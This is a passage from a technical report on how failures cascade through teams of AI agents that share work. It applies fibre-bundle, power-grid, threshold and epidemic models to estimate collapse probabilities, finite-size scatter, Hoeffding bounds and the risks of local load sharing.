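Collapse comes without warning when capacities are evenly spread, starting loads are equal, and the strongest agent has less than twice the capacity of the weakest. Yağan found the same factor of two for transmission lines with evenly spread loads and proportional spare capacity. Similar agents, such as forty copies of one model with the same tools, could easily meet this condition. Capacities spread from 0 to 1 are a misleading example here, because the weakest agents always fail early.

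Even when there is a warning, it may be too brief to help. Yağan's example has lines with loads spread evenly from 10 to 50:

| Spare capacity, as a share of starting load | Initial loss at which overload failures begin | Initial loss beyond which every line fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 70% | 18.9% | 20.3% |

Zhang and Yağan suggest that operators could treat the extra failures in a case like the second as an early warning. But in a group of forty agents, 18.9% is 7.6 and 20.3% is 8.1, so only a loss of exactly eight would give the warning. Losing seven would cause no further failures, and losing nine would bring down the whole group.

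A sudden drop is not always the last one. In another of Yağan's examples, increasing the initial loss first caused a sudden but limited drop in the number of surviving lines, then a gradual decline, and finally a total collapse.

Simulations with 100,000 to a million lines matched these predictions almost perfectly. The predictions were much less accurate for four standard test grids of 30 to 300 lines, especially near the transition, because results for small groups scatter around the average.

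### What an assessor has to measure

The calculation needs four inputs:

- the load on each agent at the busiest time the estimate has to cover, and how much it differs between agents;
- the distribution of capacities across the agents;
- the redistribution rule, including any work that is dropped or duplicated;
- the fraction of agents that a single event might remove.

The average and range of the agents' capacities are not enough to determine the feedback slope, which depends on how many agents have a capacity just above the load they would have to carry. In a well-run team these are the weakest few agents, so testing only a handful may miss them.

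The equal-sharing equation is also less reliable when a dispatcher does not share work equally. Scala and colleagues note that, for systems in which one failure affects distant units, assuming equal sharing can correctly predict whether the transition is sudden but still give the wrong load at which it occurs.

A small amount of duplicated work can also raise the failure fraction sharply. Suppose retries turn every ten tasks from failed agents into eleven. The load on each survivor becomes L × (1 + 0.1 × X) / (1 − X). If capacities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the retries raise the failure fraction only from 0.28 to 0.29 at L = 0.20, but from 0.40 to 1 at L = 0.24.

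An error in the starting load has a similar effect. If the true load is 5% higher than the measured one, the results are:

| Measured load L | Estimated X | X at the true load |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Pradhan and colleagues measure this sensitivity by dividing the change in the surviving fraction by the tiny change in load that causes it. For this spread of capacities, the sensitivity is 1 / √(1 − 4L), which is about 1.7 at L = 0.16, 5 at L = 0.24, and infinite at the transition. Overestimating every capacity by 5% has the same effect as underestimating the load by about 5%, because the surviving fraction depends only on the ratio of load to capacity.

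An algebra error can be just as serious. *Closed-Form Formula for d_critical(a_0) in Large Fully Connected Power Grids* (2026) re-examines a 2010 model by Kadloor and Santhi in which identical generators each receive a random extra load. When the generators start at 80% of capacity, the system survives if the average extra load is at most 4.93% of capacity. The figures in the 2010 paper put the limit at about 4.85%, which is what the calculation gives if one minus sign is changed to a plus. For an average extra load of 4.9%, the correct formula predicts that the cascade will stop, while the one with the wrong sign predicts that every generator will fail. The transition also gives little warning, because about 95% of the generators still survive at the limit and none survive just above it.

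For language-model agents, an error of only 5% would be a good result. In Kutomanov's tests, a change in the mix of work halved the capacity of GPT-4o mini. When inputs are this uncertain, an assessor should calculate X for the whole plausible range of loads and capacities, and report how much the load could rise before the transition. With capacities spread evenly from 0 to 1, that margin is 25% at L = 0.20 and about 4% at L = 0.24. The failure fractions at those loads, 0.28 and 0.40, differ much less.

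## How far outcomes scatter around the average

The mean-field estimate for the forty claims agents was that losing four at once would bring down all forty. That calculation treats the agents' capacities as a smooth spread from 12 to 20 files an hour, so some agents are always just above 12. A real group has forty specific capacities, and if the operator has not measured them, each is in effect a random draw from the spread.

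After four agents crash, the other 36 carry 12.2 files an hour each. On average, one of them has a capacity below 12.2. But in 36% of draws none does, and the cascade never starts. In some other draws it dies out after a few failures. The group has a roughly even chance of losing every agent or losing only the original four and at most a handful more.

Pradhan and colleagues consider the focus on fluctuations, rather than averages, to be physicists' most important contribution to the study of fracture. They reason that an engineer usually has one sample to worry about, and the right fluctuation can break it. An operator with one team of agents is in the same position.

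### A formula for the scatter

Suppose the capacities of N agents are independent random draws. At the load where the mean-field cascade stops, each agent is overloaded with probability X. Counting the overloaded agents is then like counting heads in N tosses of a biased coin, so their share of the group has variance X(1 − X)/N.

Feedback amplifies these chance differences. If a draw happens to contain a few extra weak agents, each extra failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − s) failures, including itself, where s is the feedback slope. The standard deviation grows by this factor and the variance by its square:

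variance of the failure fraction ≈ X(1 − X) / (N(1 − s)²)

With capacities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula gives these standard deviations:

| Starting load L | Mean-field X | Feedback slope s | Standard deviation, N = 100 | Standard deviation, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

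At L = 0.20, a group of 100 would typically lose between 20 and 35 agents. Making the group a hundred times larger reduces the standard deviation only tenfold.

*Limit Theorems for Default Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Amini, Cao and Sulem, 2021) proves a result of the same form for bank failures that spread through a random network. As the network grows, the distribution of the number of failed banks approaches a bell curve whose width is proportional to the square root of the number of banks. The result includes an amplifying factor that corresponds to 1/(1 − s). The proof assumes that the equivalent of s is below 1 and that the best-connected banks don't have too many links. Amini and colleagues caution that such results are relevant only when the network is large.

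### Why the formula fails near the transition

The formula treats s as a constant, but s rises as more agents fail. At L = 0.24, s is 0.67 at the mean-field estimate of X = 0.40 and reaches 1 at X = 0.51. The equation for X has a second solution at 0.60, only 1.4 standard deviations above the estimate. A cascade that passes X = 0.60 will usually continue until every agent has failed.

Total collapse, at X = 1, is four standard deviations above the estimate, yet its real probability for a group of 100 is about one in six. If outcomes followed a bell curve, the probability would be less than one in ten thousand.

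That probability depends on how much the transition varies from group to group. With capacities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the transition comes when each survivor carries a load of 0.5, which half the agents can carry on average. In a random group of N agents, the share that can carry it has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N. The transition equals the load times this share, so its standard deviation is about 0.25/√N.

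The average transition is also higher in small groups. For a single agent it is 0.5, the average capacity, and for two agents it is 0.42. It then falls towards the mean-field value of 0.25. A bell curve with the right average and standard deviation gives these approximate results:

| Number of agents | Average transition | Standard deviation of the transition | Chance of total collapse at L = 0.24 |
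|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.264 | 0.025 | 1 in 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.253 | 0.008 | 1 in 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.251 | 0.0025 | less than 1 in 10,000 |

At L = 0.20, the chance of total collapse is already below 1% in a group of 100. How much the scatter matters therefore depends on the group's size and its distance from the transition.

*Fiber Bundle model with Highly Disordered Breaking Thresholds* (2015) measured how quickly the average transition point of fibre bundles under equal sharing approaches its infinite-size value as the number of fibres, N, grows. The breaking strengths were spread over several powers of ten. The gap between the finite and infinite values shrank as a power of N that depended on the width of the spread. For the widest spreads it was close to N^(−2/3), so a bundle ten times larger has a gap about 4.6 times smaller. Random scatter shrinks more slowly, by a factor of 3.2 for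 each tenfold increase in N, so it is the larger effect in large groups.

*Size effects in statistical fracture* (2009) explains that as a bundle of fibres grows, the load it can bear per fibre settles at a value above zero under equal sharing but can fall towards zero under local sharing. However, *Size scaling of failure strength with fat-tailed disorder* (2017) found that a bundle's strength can increase with its size when a few fibres are enormously stronger than the rest. A single fibre can then determine the strength of the entire bundle, and a larger bundle is more likely to contain a very strong one. Copies of one model with the same tools are unlikely to differ so widely in strength.

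### The exact distribution

For a small group, there is no need for an approximation. Burkholz and colleagues derived the probability of every possible outcome when all the units are linked to one another. Under equal sharing, each survivor carries a load of L_k = N × L / (N − k) after k failures, and the probability that the cascade stops after exactly k failures is

P(k) = C(N, k) × (1 − F(L_k))^(N − k) × p_k

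Each of the three factors has a simple meaning:

- C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k agents fail.
- (1 − F(L_k))^(N − k) is the probability that all the other agents can carry the final load.
- p_k is the probability that the k chosen agents bring one another down, with at least one too weak for the load at every stage.

The last factor is the hardest to calculate, because it is not enough for all k agents to be weaker than the final load. If none of them is too weak for the starting load, the cascade never begins. For one agent, p_1 is simply F(L). For two, either can fail first and overload the other, which gives 2 × F(L) × F(L_1). This counts the cases in which both fail at once twice, so p_2 = 2 × F(L) × F(L_1) − F(L)². Burkholz and colleagues extend this correction for double counting to any k:

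p_k = sum over l from 0 to k − 1 of (−1)^(k + l + 1) × C(k, l) × F(L_l)^(k − l) × p_l, with p_0 = 1

For five agents with capacities drawn evenly from 0 to 1, the results are:

| Agents that fail | Probability at L = 0.20 | Probability at L = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 25.4% |
| 1 | 31.6% | 28.8% |
| 2 | 17.8% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 18.7% |

A group can't end with exactly four failures, because the last agent would have to do all the work, which is at least as much as the strongest possible agent can handle. At L = 0.20 the average loss is 28.2%, and the mean-field estimate is close at 27.6%, even with only five agents. However, one group in ten loses all five agents.

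Burkholz and colleagues note that F(L_k) can be any probability of failure that depends on how many other agents have failed, so the formula also applies to agents without sharp capacities. An assessor who has measured how often agents fail at each load can use those frequencies directly as F(L_k).

### Two-peaked outcomes

In the five-agent table, the likely results are a small loss or a total one. Burkholz and colleagues found the same pattern for 30 fibres with normally distributed strengths. They also studied 50 units in a constant-load model, in which each unit's burden is the share of the others that have failed. When the units' thresholds varied widely, outcomes formed a single symmetrical peak around the average. As the thresholds became more alike, the peak broadened and then split in two.

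Outcomes can scatter more when units are similar. If their thresholds are close together, a small rise in the burden pushes many units over their limits at once. The feedback slope is then high, so chance differences between draws have a large effect.

Burkholz and colleagues also analysed a star network, in which every outer unit is linked only to a central one. An agent team that depends on a single coordinating agent has a similar shape. In the constant-load model, the rest of the network affects an outer unit only through whether the centre has failed. Most units fail if the centre does, and few fail otherwise.

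These two peaks remain however large the star grows. Suppose the thresholds have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. In an infinitely large star, the formula gives an 84% chance of losing 11% of the units and a 16% chance of losing 89%, so the average loss is 23% even though a loss of that size never occurs.

The number of peaks in the distribution of outcomes depends on what the centre passes on when it fails. If it splits a fixed burden among all the outer units, each receives very little, and the distribution has only one peak even though the centre usually fails. If it passes on its whole load, as in a fibre bundle, two peaks can still occur, though they are often close together.

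The distribution of outcomes can also have two peaks when every capacity is known. Zhong, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the cascading dynamics in complex networks*, simulated networks of 500 units in which traffic takes the shortest route and each unit can carry 10% more than its starting load. They removed one unit at a time and recorded the damage. Depending on the type of network and the number of links, the cascade was often either very small or large. In a test power grid of 118 units, removing one unit led to the loss of nearly 40% of the grid, while removing another with a similar load led to the loss of only a few units.

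In two of the three network types, the number of units that failed in the first round was a poor guide to the final loss. The load on those units and the number of rounds were better guides. An operator who counts early failures could therefore miss the signs of a large cascade.

Other networks usually have no simple formula for the distribution. *Efficient message passing for cascade size distributions* (Burkholz, 2019) provides an algorithm that is exact for finite networks without loops and approximate for the rest. The alternative is to simulate the distribution by drawing the capacities many times, running the cascade each time and counting the outcomes.

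### Do two peaks persist in very large groups?

Burkholz and colleagues simulated the constant-load model for much larger groups and still found two peaks with ten million units. They concluded that all real-world systems need corrections for finite size. If this were true in general, the variance formula would be useless and no deployment would be large enough for the mean-field estimate to be reliable.

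However, they ran this test almost exactly at a transition. The thresholds had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the mean-field estimate is X = 0.5. The threshold density at that point is 0.399/0.4, which gives a feedback slope of 0.997. For 10,000 units, the variance formula would give a standard deviation of 1.9, which is impossible for a fraction between 0 and 1.

The two peaks also move together as the group grows. Close to this transition, a chance difference of size N^(−1/2) in the thresholds moves the outcome by about N^(−1/6), which shrinks very slowly. An approximate calculation from the model gives these positions:

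| Number of units | Lower peak | Upper peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 1 million | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 10 million | 0.47 | 0.53 |

By the same calculation, the peaks merge at around 80 million units. With 10 million units, an operator who expected to lose half the system would lose about 47% or 53%, so the average would be a good guide. With 10,000, the difference between the peaks would matter much more.

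The problem disappears if the thresholds vary modestly more, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.4. The slope then drops to 0.80, and the formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.025 for the outcomes with 10,000 units. The distribution of outcomes has a single peak.

This largely reconciles the result with the limited variation that Lorenz and colleagues reported in 2009. In their map of the same model, the sudden jump between small and large losses disappears above a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.4. Burkholz and colleagues used those values for their largest simulations. The later paper is right that small groups can vary widely even at some distance from the transition, but its ten-million-unit result does not show this for large groups.

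The test also does not cover equal sharing of whole loads, since Burkholz and colleagues used only 30 units for that case. The upper peak in that case is total collapse. As the group grows, total collapse becomes less likely (see the table of collapse probabilities at L = 0.24), but the peak does not move towards the lower one.

### When one failure starts the cascade

Two papers from 2026 extend the mathematics of finite populations in Granovetter's model of riots. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) calculates the probability that exactly k people end up taking part in a riot that starts with one instigator. In terms of overload, one agent fails for an outside reason, and each failure adds a fixed burden of 1/N to every other agent. Under equal sharing, each failure adds more load than the last because fewer agents remain to share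 it. The paper's probabilities therefore do not apply to equal sharing, although its method does.

Fontanari's formula has the same three factors as the one for fibre bundles, and a step-by-step rule gives the third. The rule is exact, but rounding errors overwhelm the computed result above about N = 100, so Fontanari used simulations for larger groups.

If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the feedback slope is exactly 1 at every stage, and the group is always at the transition. Fontanari solved this case completely. In a group of 100, only the instigator fails in 37% of cases, and all 100 fail in 1%. On average, about 12 fail. In a group of 10,000, the average is about 125, because the average share that fails shrinks only as N^(−1/2).

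Fontanari also measured how wide the transition is in a finite group. Instead of a single point, such a group has a critical window, a range of thresholds over which its behaviour changes gradually. The width of this window depends on the strongest agents:

- **Few agents are nearly immune:** the window shrinks as N^(−1/2), so it is ten times narrower for 10,000 agents than for 100.
- **Many agents are nearly immune:** the window shrinks only as 1/ln N, so it is just half as wide for 10,000 agents as for 100.

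When many agents are nearly immune, losses grow smoothly from zero instead of jumping to everyone, so a slowly shrinking window is less of a concern. At the transition in one such case, the average number of failures, including the agent that starts the cascade, stays near 2 however large the group is. Fontanari's first paper estimated 1.20 from simulations, and the second corrected the figure.

### Rare large cascades

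*Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (Fontanari, 2026) shows that when the average predicts a small cascade, the probability of a large one generally falls exponentially with the number of agents, N, away from the transition. A large cascade needs unusually many agents with low thresholds, and those thresholds must be spaced so that another agent is ready to fail at every step.

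The first paper had assumed that the spacing needed no separate treatment in a large group. This is true when low thresholds are the most common kind, but it can be badly wrong when they are rare. For example, suppose the share of agents with a threshold below x is x², so only 1% have one below 0.1. The earlier method then gives odds of about one in 2 million that half of a group of 100 will fail, while the corrected one gives about one in 8 trillion. Both figures leave out factors that change more slowly with N.

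These odds also depend on the agents' capacities being independent. If one event can weaken many agents at once, the chance of that event matters far more than the chance of an unlucky draw.

### How many failures follow one more

The factor 1/(1 − s) is only an average, and the actual number of failures that follow from one more varies a great deal. Fontanari gives its distribution for a large group in which the cascade stays small:

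P(k) = e^(−sk) × (sk)^(k − 1) / k!

The same distribution applies to equal sharing if s stays nearly constant during the cascade. At L = 0.24, where s is 0.67, the average is 3 failures and the standard deviation is 4.2. But just over half the time, the extra failure causes no others. An operator who watched a few agents crash without causing other failures could easily conclude that the group had plenty of spare capacity.

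At s = 1, the probability of k failures falls roughly as k^(−3/2), so a burst ten times larger is only about 32 times rarer. Physicists see this pattern and a steeper one when they slowly increase the load on a fibre bundle and count how many fibres break at each step. In *Fiber Bundle model with Highly Disordered Breaking Thresholds*, the exponent changed from 3/2 to 5/2 as the bursts got larger, and at 5/2 a burst ten times larger is about 316 times rarer. Most bursts in such a record happen while the bundle is far from breaking, so an operator who used a similar record to predict failures near the transition would underestimate the chance of a large burst.

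## Turning the estimate into a bound with a stated probability

The average loss can exceed the mean-field estimate. When capacities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the starting load is L = 0.24, the mean-field estimate is 40%, but about one in six groups of 100 agents loses everyone. Those groups alone add 17 percentage points to the average. The other groups lose about 36% of their agents, by an approximate calculation, so the overall average is roughly 47%.

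The estimate can also be too high. In groups of five, the average loss is slightly above the estimate at L = 0.20, but at L = 0.24 the exact formula from Burkholz and colleagues gives an average loss of 37.0%, below the estimate of 40%. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound, even on the average loss. An operator who wants to promise that "with 99% probability, no more than half of the agents will fail" needs a different calculation.

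### A test at twice the load

Under equal sharing, each survivor's load rises as other agents fail, reaching twice its starting level once half of the agents have failed. A cascade can therefore pass the halfway point only if more than half of the agents would fail at double load.

The same reasoning works for any number of failures k in a group of N agents. After k failures, the load on each survivor is L / (1 − k/N). A cascade can continue beyond k failures only if more than k agents have a capacity at or below that load.

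An operator who can test every agent in the team can get a limit that involves no probability. Suppose the operator runs each of forty agents at twice its normal load and 18 fail. An overload cascade can then take out at most those 18. Two other agents could also crash from outside causes without changing this limit, because 18 plus 2 is no more than half of the team. This worst-case limit holds as long as the survivors share work equally and perform as they did in the test.

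More often, the operator knows only what share of similar agents fail at a given load. The number of weak agents in a particular team is then random.

### The binomial bound and the clearance

If capacities are independent, each agent has a probability F(L / (1 − k/N)) of being too weak for the load after k failures. The number of such agents in the group then follows a binomial distribution. For the cascade to pass k failures, their share has to exceed its expected value by more than

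D = k/N − F(L / (1 − k/N))

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory from 1963, limits the chance of such an excess. As long as D is positive,

P(more than k failures) ≤ exp(−2ND²)

The bound is strongest at the k where D is largest. This largest value is the clearance, the maximum gap between a failure fraction above the mean-field estimate and the fraction of agents that the resulting load would overload. The clearance shrinks to zero at the transition, and above the transition the method gives no bound.

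With capacities spread evenly from 0 to 1, D is x − L / (1 − x) at a failure fraction of x. It is largest at x = 1 − √L, where the clearance is

1 − 2√L

When L = 0.20, the clearance is 0.106 and occurs at a failure fraction of about 55%. When L = 0.24, it is only 0.020 and occurs at about 51%. The table compares the bound with the exact binomial probability and with the approximate chance that every agent fails.

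| Starting load L | Number of agents | Failure fraction to pass | Hoeffding bound | Exact binomial probability | Approximate chance of total collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100 | 55% | 0.11 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| 0.20 | 1,000 | 55% | under 1 in a billion | under 1 in a billion | under 1 in a billion |
| 0.24 | 100 | 51% | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 0.24 | 1,000 | 51% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
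| 0.24 | 10,000 | 51% | 0.0003 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |

The Hoeffding bound falls to 1% with about 58 agents at L = 0.16, 207 at L = 0.20 and 5,640 at L = 0.24. The number of agents needed is inversely proportional to the square of the clearance, so halving the clearance quadruples that number.

An operator can also fix the probability first and solve for the failure fraction. For a 1% chance of passing the limit, D has to be at least √(ln 100 / 2N). The smallest failure fraction with a gap that large is the 99% limit:

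| Number of agents | 99% limit at L = 0.20 | 99% limit at L = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | none |
| 1,000 | 36.1% | none |
| 10,000 | 30.2% | 45.8% |
| Mean-field estimate | 27.6% | 40.0% |

"None" means the inequality cannot rule out total collapse at this confidence level. For 1,000 agents at L = 0.20, the operator can promise a loss of at most 36.1%, which is 8.5 percentage points more than the estimate.

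### How much the bound overstates the risk

Hoeffding's inequality is convenient because it needs only N and D, but a spreadsheet can calculate the binomial probability exactly. Using the exact probability reduces the group sizes needed for a 1% limit to roughly 110 at L = 0.20 and 3,300 at L = 0.24.

The exact calculation matters most when weak agents are rare. After three of the forty claims agents fail, all the survivors can handle the load, so an overload cascade cannot go further. The exact binomial probability that it does is zero, but Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.64. The inequality allows for the same scatter whether the expected share of weak agents is 0% or 50%, although the actual scatter is much smaller near 0%.

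Even the exact binomial probability is too high, because it includes cases where the agents are weak enough to fail but the cascade stops before reaching them all. In Fontanari's results for the riot model, when thresholds are spread evenly and fifty agents are all weak enough to fail by the final stage, a single initial failure sets off all fifty only about one time in 19. The difference is smaller in the overload example, where the binomial probability for 100 agents at L = 0.20 is 0.013 and the chance of total collapse is about 0.005.

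The estimates of total collapse depend on how far the average transition in a finite group lies above the mean-field value. The transition is the highest point on the curve of work done plotted against load per survivor, and in a finite group random variation in the curve tends to raise that point. Janson, Louchard and Martin-Löf calculated the constant that sets the size of this effect, which rounds to 0.996, to many decimal places in *The maximum of Brownian motion with parabolic drift* (2010). With capacities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average transition is about 0.25 + 0.31 / N^(2/3). Unlike the binomial bound, this is an approximation, so an operator can use it to judge how cautious the bound is but not as a substitute for the bound.

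### When the assumptions fail

A failed assumption can make the bound overstate the probability of a large cascade, which is safe, or understate it, which is unsafe, depending on which assumption fails.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors share work equally | The dispatcher favours agents with the most spare capacity | Usually safe |
| | The dispatcher overloads some agents while others have room | Unsafe |
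| Capacities are independent | One event weakens many agents at once | Unsafe |
| The capacity distribution is correct | Tests overstate what agents can handle | Unsafe |
| Agents start with equal loads | The agents that fail first had more work than average | Unsafe |
| Each task moves exactly once | The system drops tasks | Safe |
| | Retries duplicate tasks | Unsafe |
| Failed agents stay down | Agents restart and take work back | Usually safe |

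Even a slightly wrong assumption can greatly weaken the bound. If retries turn every ten tasks from failed agents into eleven, the clearance at L = 0.20 drops from 0.106 to 0.082, and the Hoeffding bound for 100 agents rises from 0.11 to 0.26. At L = 0.24, the same retries eliminate the clearance.

Measurement errors reduce the clearance directly. If the true share of agents that fail the load test is five percentage points higher than the measured share, the clearance at L = 0.20 falls to 0.056, and the bound for 1,000 agents rises from less than one in a billion to 0.002. At L = 0.24, an error of just over two points leaves no bound. By the same inequality, an operator needs about 5,760 independent tests to be 99% confident that the true share is no more than two points above the measured one, or about 920 tests for a margin of five points.

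The bound can also account for an outside event that removes agents at random. If 10 agents in a group of 100 crash at L = 0.20, the other 90 start with a load of 0.222 each, which gives a clearance of 0.057. The probability of losing more than about 53% of those 90 agents is then at most 0.55. For a group of 1,000 that loses 100 agents, the equivalent bound is 0.003.

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend for agents that run the same model, because they may all have the same weakness, and a larger group does not help in that case.

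### Why mean-field estimates are safe for some epidemics

For some models of disease, mean-field equations never underestimate the probability of infection. Simon and Kiss (2017) proved this in *On bounding exact models of epidemic spread on networks* for diseases that people can catch again after they recover, on any network of contacts. The equations treat the states of two neighbours as independent. In the full model, an infected person's neighbours are more likely than average to be infected already, so pairs of one infected and one healthy neighbour are no more common than independence implies, and usually rarer. Every new infection needs such a pair, so the equations overestimate the rate of infection. More infection in one place never slows its spread elsewhere, so the calculated probabilities stay at or above the true ones.

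*Some aspects of the Markovian SIRS epidemic on networks* (2019) extends this reasoning to diseases that leave people temporarily immune. If infections cluster in the same way, a planner using the mean-field model would be "always on the safe side".

The proof doesn't apply to overload because it requires the infection rate to be proportional to the number of infected neighbours. Under equal sharing, the load on each survivor rises faster and faster as agents fail. At L = 0.24, if 40% of the agents fail, the resulting load overloads exactly 40% of the agents. If the failure fraction is instead equally likely to be 30% or 50%, the average is still 40%, but the resulting loads overload 34.3% and 48% of the agents, or 41.1% on average. Chance variation therefore adds failures that the mean-field calculation misses.

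This is an example of Jensen's inequality. Where a curve bends upwards, the average of its values is higher than its value at the average, and the reverse is true where it bends downwards. In *Epidemics on Hypergraphs*, Higham and de Kergorlay (2021) use the downward case to show that mean-field equations overestimate infection when each additional infected person in a group adds less risk than the last. They also state that the equations underestimate infection for other kinds of response, such as when a disease spreads only once a certain number of people in a group are infected. Jensen's inequality supports this second claim only if the curve bends upwards throughout, which a threshold curve does not.

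An overload curve doesn't either, because it flattens once every agent is overloaded. This is why the average loss in groups of five can be above the mean-field estimate at one load and below it at another.

The estimate can be accurate even without a guarantee. When Higham and de Kergorlay simulated 400 people under a threshold response, the mean-field equations matched the average of ten runs about as closely as they did in the cases with a guarantee.

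In a second paper, *Mean Field Analysis of Hypergraph Contagion Models* (2021), Higham and de Kergorlay recover a guarantee by replacing the curved response with a straight line that is never below it. For example, if a disease spreads only when at least five people in a group are infected, each infected person in the straight-line version adds a fifth of the risk that five would pose. If the disease dies out in this version, the expected level of infection in the original model also falls to zero.

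This method does not help with equal sharing when capacities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The share of overloaded agents reaches 100% when the failure fraction is 1 − L, before every agent has failed. Any straight line that stays above the curve leads to total failure, so the method gives no bound below 100%.

### Choosing between an average, a quantile and expected shortfall

An operator can rely on the average, without a bound on large cascades, when harm is proportional to the number of failures and the operator can pool many separate systems. Suppose a company runs 1,000 separate teams of five agents at L = 0.20, and every failed agent costs the same to restart. The teams lose 1.41 agents each on average, or 1,410 in total. If the teams fail independently of one another, there is a 95% chance that the total will be within about 95 agents of 1,410, even though one team in ten collapses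 completely.

For a customer who depends on one of those teams, the average loss of 28% is a poor guide to the one-in-ten chance of having no service. The customer could instead use a high quantile, which is a level that the loss has a stated probability of not exceeding. The 99% limits in the earlier table are upper bounds on such a quantile.

A quantile can change sharply with a small change in the chosen probability. For a team of five at L = 0.20, the loss is at most three agents with 89% probability, but at 90% the limit rises to all five. Expected shortfall, the average loss over a chosen worst share of outcomes, changes more gradually. It is 78% of the team for the worst fifth of outcomes, 87% for the worst 15% and 100% for the worst tenth. It suits an operator who cares about both how often losses exceed a limit and how large those losses are.

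The binomial bound can also limit expected shortfall, which here is the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes. For 1,000 agents at L = 0.20, at most 1% of outcomes exceed a loss of 36.1%, and almost none exceed 55.3%. One fifth of the worst 5% can therefore have losses as high as 55.3%, and the rest can have losses as high as 36.1%, so the average is at most about 40%.

A decision can depend on whether we measure risk by the average size of a cascade or by the chance of a large one. Burkholz and Quackenbush (2019), in *Cascade Size Distributions*, give an example with eight people and one dose of vaccine. Three of the people are in close contact with one another, the other five are in looser contact, and a single link joins the two groups. Vaccinating the person at the larger group's end of the link minimizes the average outbreak, but vaccinating the person at the other end minimizes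 the chance that at least three-quarters of the people are infected. Burkholz and Quackenbush suggest that the second choice may be better when hospital capacity is limited. Their model describes infection rather than overload, but an operator with one spare agent to assign could face the same trade-off.

Reporting the risk separately for each cascade size keeps an average from hiding rare large losses. *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data* (2019) does this for power lines. It classifies cascades as small, medium or large by the number of successive rounds of outages, and multiplies the probability of each blackout size by its cost.

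An operator could do the same for the team of five at L = 0.20. Suppose losing one to three agents costs $1,000 and losing all five costs $50,000. Partial losses happen 57% of the time and add about $570 to the expected cost, while losing all five happens 10% of the time and adds about $5,100, or 90% of the expected cost.

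## When work passes only to a few neighbours

The clearance and the binomial bound both rely on equal sharing. But an agent may have only one or two designated backups, and a routing rule like the one in DEALS forwards tasks only to linked agents. When sharing is local in this way, the mean-field estimate can fail completely.

Suppose a hundred agents form a ring, each with a load of 1 and a capacity of 1.4, and one of them crashes. If all the others share its work equally, the load on each rises to 1.01 and none of them is overloaded. The group could lose 28 agents at once without overloading any of the rest.

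Now suppose only the two agents next to a failed one take over its work. The load on each rises to 1.5, and both fail. Each passes its 1.5 to the next agent along, which now has a load of 2.5 and fails too. The agent after that receives 2.5 and reaches 3.5, and so on round the ring. After 50 rounds, all hundred agents have failed, even though the first agent to crash had a load of only 1 and the survivors of that crash had a combined spare capacity of almost 40.

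The forty claims agents would also be much less safe in a ring. With 11 files an hour each and capacities between 12 and 20, they can lose three agents under equal sharing without any further failures. In a ring, a single crash raises the load on each neighbour to 16.5 files an hour, and there is an 81% chance that at least one of the two fails. If that happens, the agents on either side of the gap must each handle at least 22 files an hour, which is more than any of them can manage, so all forty fail.

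### Longer chains can bear less per agent

When neighbouring agents in a chain fail, they leave a gap, and the survivors at its two edges share the work. A survivor with l failed agents directly to its left and r directly to its right has a load of

L × (1 + (l + r) / 2)

*The local load sharing fiber bundle model in higher dimensions* (Sinha, Kjellstadli and Hansen, 2015) uses this rule. With capacities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and L = 0.20, a gap of eight failed agents raises the load on the agent at each edge to 1, the most any agent could handle. The gap then grows until the whole chain has failed.

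A longer chain has more places where such a gap can form. For a ring at L = 0.20, the calculated chance of total collapse is about 25% with 20 agents, 76% with 100, and over 99% with 500. Under equal sharing, by contrast, the chance for 100 agents is only about 0.5%, and adding agents reduces it further.

Pradhan and colleagues calculate that the total load a chain of N fibres can bear grows only as N / ln N when capacities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The load per fibre therefore falls as 1 / ln N, so going from 100 agents to 10,000 would roughly halve the load each could safely carry. *Statistical Physics of Fracture, Friction and Earthquake* (2011) attributes this to extreme values, since the largest weak cluster grows as ln N and one bad cluster is enough to break the bundle. Simulations in *Failure properties of fiber bundle models* found the same decline whether a failed fibre's load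 went to both sides or only to one. The one-sided version resembles a system in which each agent has a single named backup.

A record of small early failures gives little warning that a cascade could run through the whole chain. When a failed agent's work passes only to its neighbours in the chain, cascades that stop on their own become exponentially rarer as their size increases, so nearly all of them are small.

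A minimum capacity limits the decline, because no agent fails from overload while its load is below that minimum. But it also makes the agents more alike, which raises the risk that one overload failure causes many others. Suppose capacities are spread evenly between a minimum c and 1, and the load rises until the weakest agent fails. Its k neighbours each receive an extra c/k, which overloads c / (1 − c) of them on average, whatever k is. This average reaches 1 when c is 0.5. So if the strongest agent has no more than twice the capacity of the weakest, the first overload failure is likely to bring down every agent. The same factor of two applies under equal sharing.

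### How random links change the outcome

A ring is an extreme case, and a few changes to it can restore much of the mean-field behaviour. In *Fibers on a graph with local load sharing*, each fibre had three neighbours instead of two, and simulations showed the same kind of transition as under equal sharing.

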